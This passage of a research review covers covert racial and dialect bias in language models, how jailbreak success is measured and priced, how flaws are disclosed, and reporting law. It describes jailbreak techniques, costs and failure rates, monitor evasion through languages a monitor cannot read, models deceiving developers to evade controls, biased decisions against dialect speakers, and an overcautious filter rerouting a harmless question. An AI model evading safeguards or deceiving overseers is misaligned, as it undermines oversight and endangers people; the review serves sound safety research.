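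The format of the question may even reverse the result. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models judge requests for charity. The models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when ranking requests side by side. When the models divided $10,000 among applicants, the racial gap was $36 if the requests differed only in the applicant's name and $121 if they also differed in other ways, which made the test less obvious.

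Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect similar to or larger than any demographic effect.

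This is the strongest null result so far. In hiring, the data rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in Lukk's study, but they do not rule it out in lending or triage. Vohra and Ravikiran also warn that names are a weak signal and that their conclusions may not extend to dialect.

### Dialect in later models

Tests of dialect have been less reassuring. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets, each with a dialect version and a standard version. Even when shown each tweet alone, the models rated the standard versions 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations more articulate. Showing both versions together widened most gaps, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect grew by about half.

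In these side-by-side tests, telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often increased the bias further. Kondapally and colleagues conclude that alignment has not reduced overt bias, contrary to the earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues. But the two results are compatible, because Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect and asked about a tweet, while Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group. A model could have learned to describe the group favorably and still judge its dialect negatively when the dialect is named.

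All three models date from 2024. The pro-white gap in name-based hiring decisions has largely disappeared from the newer models in these audits, but the dialect studies don't cover models as recent as those Vohra and Ravikiran tested.

### Why training on direct questions could miss covert bias

Covert bias probably survives alignment training partly because a reward model scores one answer to one prompt, while the bias is a difference between answers to different prompts. Suppose a model shortlists 62 of 100 applicants who write in standard English and 55 of 100 equally good ones who write in dialect. A human rater can recognize a racist statement from a single answer, but each rejection may look reasonable by itself, so the rater has nothing to mark down. If shortlisting and rejecting an applicant earn the same reward, the formula that Rafailov and colleagues derived implies that the trained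 model will choose between them with the same probabilities as the reference model.

The argument describes a case of mismatched generalisation. It is plausible, but none of these studies tests it. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a statistics blog post on an early version of Bai's study, similarly argues that fine-tuning changes a model's responses only to a certain range of inputs. Hofmann and colleagues add a social explanation, which is also conjecture. Developers know about overt racism, so they filter it from the data and train against it, but few people notice the covert kind.

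Sun and colleagues have the most direct evidence of how hidden prejudices survive alignment training. They propose that an aligned model suppresses stereotypes when it represents a prompt as being about race, but that ambiguous words don't trigger this suppression. In Llama 3 8B, they replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with activations from a prompt that was plainly about race, and stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Fine-tuning the model to interpret the words as racial lowered the rate to 42.4 percent.

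These interventions show that how the model interprets the words affects the result. They don't fully establish the rest of the explanation. The 8B model still gave biased answers to 61.1 percent of direct questions, so it had much less restraint to trigger than the 70B model. The fine-tuning examples also discussed racial disparities, which may have directly taught the model to avoid stereotypes.

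Other stages of training may work against dialect speakers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research showing that pretraining data filters disproportionately remove African American language, and that reward models often score it lower than standard English. These faults have been measured, but the measurements don't show how much of the bias in later decisions each one causes.

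Training can reduce some covert bias. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. When the model saw the tweets separately, the gap in ratings narrowed on about half the traits but widened on others. The results were no more consistent when it saw them side by side. Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the directions for race and gender in the models' activations, which reduced bias in every hiring scenario they tried.

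### A weakness that needs no attacker

Unlike a jailbreak, covert bias can affect a person who writes an ordinary cover letter, or a patient who never uses the model and doesn't know that a clinic does. Output filters are unlikely to help, because a slightly lower score contains no offensive text. An applicant can't detect the bias from a single decision, because it shows only when many decisions are compared.

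Dialect can also affect the answers users get. Haq and Saldías gave two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, the same tasks but varied the cues about the user's identity. When the user stated that he was a Black man, the models refused more often. When the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, they almost never refused, but their answers on topics such as politics and religion were more negative. Haq and Saldías conclude that the models' safety behaviour depends too much on explicit identity words. But they tested each dialect with a single invented instruction, so the models may have been responding partly to its casual tone.

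## How is the weakness measured, and what do the scores mean?

Researchers can count harmful answers one at a time, whereas covert prejudice appears only when they compare many decisions. Jailbreak scores are still hard to interpret, because the same attack on the same model can score 2 percent or 87 percent depending on how many tries the attacker gets. The choice of judge can matter nearly as much.

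### One test from request to score

In July 2026, FAR.AI, the institute that later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, published a comparison of leading commercial models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in enough detail for us to follow it from start to finish.

The researchers began with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half of the requests openly state a harmful purpose. The other half mention no purpose but ask for technical details that have hardly any legitimate use. A jailbroken open-weight model drafted most of the requests, and two outside specialists reviewed each of the technical ones.

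The researchers then built 1,500 attacks by combining 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. They combined the techniques at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. Each attack is a template that accepts any of the requests. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be stronger but cost far more to run.

The tested model answered through its provider's standard API. A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of the harmful content on a checklist it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 for both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on the checklist.

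Timm and colleagues calculate the attack success rate separately for each domain, and call an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least three quarters of a domain's 72 requests, or 54. Running every attack on every request would have required more than two million answers from four models. So they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, and tried it on 24 new ones only if it succeeded on at least half. If it also succeeded on at least half of the 24, they ran it on the full set.

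### What the judge can get wrong

In the past, researchers often scored jailbreaks by the opening words of the model's answer, counting a success if it began with something like "Sure, I can help with that". This rule was crude but workable when refusals nearly always began with the same few phrases, as they did in the models that Qi and colleagues studied.

A judge that only checks for a refusal fails with newer models, because OpenAI now trains its models to give "safe completions", which engage with a request but leave out the dangerous part. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, gives the example of a model that responds to a request for help with making explosives with a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture. The judge would count this as a successful jailbreak. It can also miss a real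 one, when an answer opens with an apology and then gives the harmful instructions.

Two public benchmarks from 2024 made scoring more consistent. HarmBench provides a common judge model, which counts even an incompetent attempt to comply as a successful attack. StrongREJECT, by Souly and others, addresses "empty jailbreaks", which get past a refusal but produce nothing useful. StrongREJECT still uses a language model to rate the answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out that this is circular, because the judge may lack the chemistry or biology knowledge needed to assess whether dangerous instructions would work.

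FAR.AI's checklists reduce this problem but don't remove it. The researchers based them on answers from a jailbroken DeepSeek model, so if that model made a mistake, an answer that repeated it could earn marks.

To check their judge, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. The judge's labels matched theirs on 89 percent. It wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the answers they considered harmless and missed 23.6 percent of those they considered harmful. These figures probably overstate the judge's accuracy a little, because the team rechecked only the 84 answers on which the labels had differed, and changed 18 of the human labels to match the judge's. The team had also balanced much of the sample by the judge's verdicts, so the error rates across the whole test may differ.

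Because the judge misses some harmful answers, an attack generally has to work on more than three-quarters of requests to score three-quarters and count as universal. If the judge missed 23.6 percent of the harmful answers to every attack, an attack that actually worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent and would not count. In biology, the judge missed a third of harmful answers, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67 percent on average. This may partly explain why the random attacks produced no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four current models. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because ten of the expert's attacks did reach three-quarters in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3.

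### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Both figures correctly describe the same attack, but 2 percent is closer to the success rate a provider would see across all attempts, and 87 percent is closer to what an attacker who keeps trying could achieve.

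The calculation also assumes that every request has the same 2 percent chance. If the model instead always complies with 2 percent of requests and never with the rest, the score stays at 2 percent however often the attacker tries. If half of the requests have a 4 percent chance and the other half have none, 100 attempts bring the score to about 49 percent. A researcher therefore can't work out the score for many attempts from the score for one, and has to run the attempts.

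Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2.3 percent of harmless answers, independently each time. Over 100 attempts per request, it would report at least one success on about 90 percent of requests, even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. This is another reason to be cautious about scores such as the 100 percent rates of Lian and colleagues, whose attack stopped once a judge counted an attempt as a success.

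FAR.AI's test is much less prone to this error because it checks whether one attack works on many requests. With the same false alarm rate, a useless attack would pass the first stage, which requires four successes out of eight, only about twice in 100,000 trials. Retesting the passing attacks on new requests also weeds out those that passed by luck.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

If two models are tested with different requests, judges or numbers of attempts, their scores may differ for reasons unrelated to the models themselves. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single protocol that developers apply consistently to the leading models. In their own survey, they did not treat a high attack success rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts or the judge was unclear.

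The attacker's access also has to be the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro's near-perfect refusal rate, for example, collapsed once testers could write the start of its answer. The model's configuration, including its version, its filters and how long it reasons before answering, has to match too.

FAR.AI describes its conditions as identical, which is nearly true. In the first stage, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at a high one. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. If so, the difference put Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why they did best.

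Testing each model without an attack also helps. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, reports a "resilience gap", the drop in the share of acceptable answers when an attack is added, with the same evaluators scoring both sets of answers. A model that answers acceptably 95 percent of the time normally and 70 percent under attack has a gap of 25 points. The gap is misleading by itself, because a model with almost no safeguards might go from 40 to 35 percent, a gap of only 5 points, and still be much more dangerous than the first.

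Small differences in attack success rates may be due to chance. On a test of 300 requests, rates of 20 and 24 percent are too close to rank two models with confidence. Yet only 16 percent of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, according to a review cited by Ulurmak and Kurban.

### Are the harmful answers any good?

An attack may get a model to answer but leave it worse at the task. Nikolić and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, call this loss the jailbreak tax. If A_base is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and A_jail is its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack, then

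$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{jail}}}{A_{\text{base}}}.$$

The accuracy of bomb-making instructions is difficult to measure, so the researchers made models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse school mathematics or multiple-choice biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to be about things like bombs and drug trafficking, which triggered refusals from the model's existing safety training. To check whether the odd wording alone made the problems harder, they wrote a parallel set about unicorns and magic potions.

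The tax reached 92 percent in the worst case. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves about 94 percent of the school problems, and a tax of that size would leave it solving fewer than 8 percent. On Claude, two attacks got past the refusal more than 99 percent of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26 percent. Other methods, such as fine-tuning the refusals away, barely reduced the Llama models' accuracy. The loss therefore came from the attacks, not from the refusal training, which is further evidence that a model can learn to refuse without losing the underlying ability.

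An attack's success rate did not predict its tax, so a high score on a refusal test is a poor guide to how useful the answers are. The ETH researchers also found that the tax was about as high on a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as on smaller ones.

Anthropic's researchers reached a different conclusion a year later. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports tests of 28 attacks on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost 7.7 percent. It lost only 2 percent under the strongest attack, which was automated.

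The two results conflict less than they appear to. Nineteen of Anthropic's 28 attacks disguised the request in a code, and the weaker models often failed because, unlike more capable ones, they couldn't decode it. The attack that reduced performance most in the ETH study had a second model rewrite the request, which may have distorted the question in ways that a more capable model couldn't correct. The ETH study also compared sizes within one generation of models, while Anthropic compared models that differed in more than size.

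The tax also persists on some tasks. Across all the Claude models, performance fell more on questions that need a lot of reasoning (21.8 percent) than on questions that mostly test recall (12.0 percent). In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40 percent on average. Anthropic advises developers not to rely on the tax when they argue that a model is safe. This seems right, because an attacker can choose among attacks, and even in the earlier study the best ones reduced performance very little.

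### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures safeguards by how long its experts need to get past them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The information it extracted was nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards, so the jailbreak tax was not protecting these systems.

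The time required had risen sharply in some cases. The institute tried to get help with biological misuse from two systems released six months apart. This took 10 minutes on the earlier system, using an attack that was already public, and more than 7 hours on the later one, which required a new attack.

Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, calls time "a pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. One reason is that luck plays a large part in any search. If two systems were equally hard to break and the attacker had the same small chance of success every minute, the later search would take at least 42 times as long as the earlier one in about 2 percent of cases. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, although the institute presumably chose this pair because the contrast was striking.

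The times also depend on the attackers. An expert in late 2025 had more experience and better tools than one a year earlier, so the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours may understate how much the defences improved. But most of those 7 hours went into finding an attack. If someone published it, then until the developer fixed the hole, the next person might need only minutes.

Davies's other comparisons show that progress has been uneven. One model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Jailbreaks therefore take hours only for some companies' models and some subjects.

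The institute tested whether more capable models are harder to fool, using data from a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked many models. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies notes a slight upward trend, but one far smaller than the 40-fold change between the two systems above. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that scale alone would not solve the problem, and these data are consistent with that.

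The institute attributes the improvement mainly to the effort companies put into their defences. The better evidence for this is its work with the companies, where it saw resistance increase after they added new training and monitoring. The weak correlation shows only that capability explains little. Greater capability can even make a system easier to attack. If a model understands a language or code that its monitoring model doesn't, a user and the model can use it for a harmful exchange undetected.

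By mid-2026, according to Gleave, a determined expert needed weeks to break the strongest systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, while FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours for an open-weight model. These are one organisation's estimates, and its experts and targets differ from the institute's, so they don't strictly extend the British series.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI measures the same difficulty in dollars. Of its 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The total spent on each model averages $58 per universal jailbreak found for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The expert's 500 attacks included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set included any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

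An average price per jailbreak is useful for someone who collects many of them, but a real attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries random attacks one by one, drops the unpromising ones early and stops at the first reliable one. This estimate also discounts near-duplicates and borderline successes.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
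|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | None found |
| Explosive | $164 | $316 | None found |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | None found |
| Biological | None found | None found | None found |

On this second estimate, jailbreaking Gemini no longer costs less than $300 in any domain. The order of the domains also changes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 as the average price of a cyber jailbreak for Grok and calls cyber its weakest domain, but on the second estimate cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The ranking of the models is the same on both estimates, and the researchers recommend reading the prices as relative.

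For the combinations where FAR.AI found no successful attack, it puts the minimum cost of finding one at about $14,200. If more than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of this kind worked, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one success 95 percent of the time. So successful attacks, if they exist, are probably rarer than that, and an attacker would have to pay for a long search. The minimum is the same for Grok's biological safeguards as for Claude's because it depends on the amount of testing, and it doesn't show that the two are equally strong.

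The price also covers only the fees for running the models. It applies to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's stock of techniques and its software for combining and judging them. It leaves out adaptive attacks, which are the most likely to succeed against a strong system. But someone who wants the answer to a single question doesn't need a jailbreak that works on three quarters of a domain, and might spend less.

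Without an attack, the models refused nearly all requests that stated a malicious purpose. Under attack, Gleave says, those requests were only slightly harder to get answered than technical requests that hid the purpose, which was one of the less expected results. He suggests that developers may see little point in defending against stated intent, since an attacker can rephrase the request, but he thinks such defenses will matter more in long projects, where a purpose is harder to hide.

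A jailbreak's price shows how hard it is to find, not how much harm it makes possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

### Is it the model or its safeguards?

FAR.AI's scores for the commercial models reflect the filters and monitors around them as well as the models' own training.

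A simple product shows why this matters. Let m be the probability that a model gives a harmful answer under attack, and f the probability that the surrounding safeguards let such an answer through. The attack then succeeds with probability

$$m\times f.$$

A model that complies with an attack 1 percent of the time and has no filters gets the same score as a model that always complies but has filters that stop 99 percent of harmful answers. The attack succeeds 1 percent of the time against both, so an outside tester can't distinguish the two systems by their scores. But if someone stole the parameters or found a way around the filters, the first model would still refuse nearly all harmful requests, while the second would comply with all of them.

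The differences between domains suggest that safeguards account for much of the resistance. General intelligence is unlikely to explain why a single model takes 5 hours to break in biology and 10 minutes elsewhere, and the UK institute notes that some monitoring models cover only one category of misuse. But developers can also concentrate refusal training on biology, which could explain the difference too.

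Anthropic could examine the model and the filter separately because it controls both. Its researchers ran the strongest automated attack on three models with 25 harmful biology requests, and between 92 and 100 percent of the exchanges got past the company's filter. Accuracy on the science questions fell by less than 5 percent. The filter clearly failed, but the 92 to 100 percent figure isn't an attack success rate in the usual sense, because it includes every exchange the filter didn't block, even any in which the model refused.

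For an open-weight model run without filters, f is 1, so scores such as the 98 to 100 percent that FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are a fair guide to what an attacker can get. Most HarmBench results, including those for Llama 2 and R2D2, also concern models without filters. Comparing them with the figures for Claude Fable 5 would mean comparing a model's training with a company's entire defence.

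When a test contains only harmful requests, a system's score doesn't show how it handles harmless ones, and a system that blocked every request would never fail. The safeguards around Fable 5 sometimes react to harmless questions. When Gleave asked it how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to a less capable model.

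## How are the weaknesses reported?

A researcher who has found a jailbreak must decide whom to tell and how much to publish. Software security researchers usually follow a practice called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the product's maker privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish without the details that would mainly help attackers. AI researchers have borrowed this practice, but it relies on somebody being able to repair the flaw, which is often not possible in a language model.

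### From discovery to publication

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that researchers lack legal protection and often don't know what to report or to whom. As a result, many don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one company when others have the same flaw. They were announcing a proposal by 34 authors that includes a standard flaw report, in which the finder would name the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and state which policy it violates.

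The finder would also state how often the bad output appears, which matters more than for most software. If an input triggers it 2 percent of the time, a developer who tries the input 20 times has a 67 percent chance of never seeing it, and may dismiss the report.

The developer then needs time to respond. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, allows companies that follow it to delay an outside evaluator's publication by up to 30 business days, about six weeks. A longer delay is allowed only if it is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase the risk.

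Researchers usually report that a safeguard failed but withhold the details that would make the model's answer useful. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from FAR.AI, reproduces part of a GPT-4o answer about a biological weapon but omits the exact ingredients and where to get them.

Lian and colleagues' attack succeeded on all 300 requests for 19 of 23 models. In an ethics section, they defend their decision to publish. They argue that developers need to understand the root causes, that the market rewards superficial safety scores, and that malicious people might find the weakness anyway. They masked harmful text in their examples, withheld "operational parameters", and ran their tests away from live products. They don't mention notifying the developers privately or waiting before they published.

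A waiting period would have done little for those 23 models, since they were all open-weight and people already had copies. But private notice might have helped Meta or Alibaba with their next models. The researchers also say they gave enough detail for others to verify the work but not enough for immediate exploitation. Doing both is hard, because anyone who can reproduce a jailbreak can also use it.

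### Why software practice fits badly

A programmer can often fix a software flaw by correcting a few lines of code, and users then install the update. A language model has no faulty line that makes it comply with a harmful request, so the developer has to retrain it or add a filter, and then test whether the change worked. If a jailbreak used to succeed 2 percent of the time, the developer needs about 150 failed attempts in a row to be 95 percent confident that the rate has fallen, and that test covers only one wording of the attack.

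The same weakness may also recur in later models. FAR.AI showed that fine-tuning could remove GPT-4's safeguards, and *Illusory Safety* reports that similar attacks still worked more than a year later on models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. According to *Security Stress Test*, the model refused every direct request for help with things like chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers then tried a jailbreak written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked every time without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. The jailbroken model also did nearly as well as usual on biology, chemistry and coding tasks.

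This jailbreak was already public, so nobody had to notify DeepSeek privately, but publication had not led to a fix. The company may have ignored the jailbreak or tried and failed to train it away. The test can't show which.

The researchers reached the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could still add a filter or replace the model, but it can't do either for copies that people have downloaded. FAR.AI's policy is to tell developers about weaknesses they can patch and to share unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. Because this weakness could be patched only in the service, it is unclear under the policy whom to tell first.

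### Where the reports go

A developer usually describes a model's safety tests and known limits in a system card, a document it publishes when it releases the model. The developer is in the best position to write one, since it can test the model with and without filters. But it chooses the tests and how to present them, and a card written for the release can't include jailbreaks found later.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, can continue after a model is released. Longpre and Appel observe that developers often limit them to security flaws. A researcher might then be paid for finding a leak of customer data but not for showing that the model gives lower ratings to people who write in dialect. Many companies accept reports only by email, which makes it hard for someone who reports a flaw to stay anonymous while helping to fix it.

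Public databases collect findings from many sources. For ordinary software, the standard catalogue is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw an official identifier. Databases of model weaknesses look similar, but their entries may carry much less authority. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, has an entry called *Ethical Dilemma Jailbreak TRIAL* about the moral dilemmas that Chua and colleagues used as an attack. Promptfoo warns that the entry's identifier is internal, not an official CVE identifier. It has not rated the attack's severity or documented any independent reproduction.

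The entry is useful to defenders because it lists which protections worked in the original study. It is a rather crude record of which models are at risk, because it lists nine as affected but gives no success rates, even though these varied widely. It also repeats the claim that the attack works better on models with more advanced reasoning. The study supports this only in part, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted the attack better than the much older GPT-3.5.

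Independent evaluators can publish findings a developer would rather leave out, and can compare companies, as FAR.AI does in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. But they need access, and they may face legal risk. A company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and those terms, read broadly, could cover safety testing. Longpre and Appel therefore want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules.

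The EU code, published four months after their proposal, contains several of the same ideas. Companies that sign it agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already accepted as safe. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not misusing personal data. The code lists bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels among the ways to monitor a model after release. This overlap doesn't prove that the proposal influenced the code.

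The proposal's most ambitious part was a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every affected developer, hosting service and government agency, and set a date for publication. The EU code has no equivalent. Without one, a researcher whose jailbreak works on eight companies' models has to contact and persuade each company separately.

### What the law requires

A law can require developers to report harm that has occurred or weaknesses that might lead to harm, and "incident" can mean either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of the term as of July 2025. Its own definition includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. The laws in California and New York mostly exclude near misses.

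| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Must a developer report a jailbreak that has harmed nobody? | No | No | Only if it seriously undermines the case that the model is safe |

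The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm:

- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's parameters
- death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as a model's expert help with a weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage

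The remaining kind of incident requires no injury, but it covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, not a user who tricks a model. A developer that learns of a reliable jailbreak for biological weapons therefore has no duty to report it as an incident unless a catastrophe follows. Lawmakers chose this limit. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

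SB 53 indirectly affects the reporting of known weaknesses. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model, and can do so in a system card. It may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it generally has to explain why. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that knew of a jailbreak relevant to that risk probably could not claim that its safeguards were unbroken.

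Certain employees can also tell the state's Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and SB 53 forbids retaliation against them. But as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, the company has no duty to report such a danger to the Office of Emergency Services, and outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation.

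New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a critical safety incident in almost the same words as SB 53, but the reporting deadline is shorter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe it did. Both states also require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

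An earlier New York State Senate version of the law defined "safety incident" more broadly, to include certain events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the critical failure of a technical control as one such event. Under that definition, a developer might have had to report a jailbreak that defeated its safeguards against weapons requests, even if nobody had misused it. The final law dropped this category of incident.

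The public will see little of what developers report, because California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that California will share the reports with legislators and the governor, but may first redact what companies call trade secrets. California's first annual report on these incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's annual reports start in 2028 and will contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents.

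In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). The definition discussed in DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) again limits incidents to harm that has occurred. The code sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

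The code requires more than the American laws do regarding known weaknesses. Before release, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies why the model's risks are acceptable and describes the limits of its safeguards. Those safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning. The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that something, such as a near miss involving its own model or a similar one, has materially undermined its justification. A reliable jailbreak for biological weapons would very probably require an update, unlike one that produces insults.

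Under this duty, the AI Office gets the full report, but the public gets at most a summary. Following the code is voluntary, but developers who don't follow it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement.

The EU rules are also the only ones of the three that might cover hidden prejudice, because they count breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents. The American definitions concern catastrophes and physical injury. Even under the EU rules, a company can report a breach only if it learns of one, and hidden prejudice is easy to miss.

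### How much detail to publish

Publishing a weakness in detail lets other developers test their own models and lets researchers check the claim. It also warns businesses planning to rely on the model. Secrecy helps less if attackers are likely to find the weakness on their own, as Lian and colleagues argue. For example, if attackers had a 5 percent chance of finding it each week, they would have about a 26 percent chance of finding it during a six-week waiting period, before the model's users had been warned.

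But attackers read the same publications. People with no skill can copy a working jailbreak thousands of times, and it may also work on models from developers who received no warning. A 26 percent risk may be worth taking if the developer uses the six weeks to repair a hosted model. Waiting only postpones the problem for open-weight copies that nobody can repair, so the choice there is whether to publish the working input at all.

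In most cases, researchers probably shouldn't publish the input used in an attack. An attacker needs that input, while defenders mainly need to know which models are affected, how often the attack works and which protections stop it. Researchers can publish those facts and give the input only to developers and trusted evaluators, although everyone else then has to take part of the result on trust.

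Researchers who are cautious about describing attacks should still be precise about their evidence. Lian and colleagues left out the limit on attempts per request, though stating it would have helped readers and been of little use to an attacker.

The case for secrecy is weakest for covert prejudice, because a test that compares job applications in two dialects is of almost no use to an attacker. Researchers can publish the whole test so employers and regulators can run it themselves. The main danger is that developers will train their models on the published examples and improve their scores without making the models' decisions fairer.

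## Is the weakness unavoidable?

Developers can often block a jailbreak once they learn of it, but it is less clear whether they can prevent all jailbreaks. The best-known argument that they cannot is mathematical.

### The impossibility argument

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two writers, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. This is the work behind the column on the alignment paradox. The model gives a text s the probability

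$$P(s)=\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s),$$

where P₋ is the bad writer's probability, P₊ is the good writer's, and α is the bad writer's weight before anyone has typed anything. Alignment training makes α small.

A prompt changes the weights, because text that the bad writer is more likely to produce is evidence that the bad writer is at work. After the prompt s, the bad writer's weight is

$$\alpha_s=\frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s)}.$$

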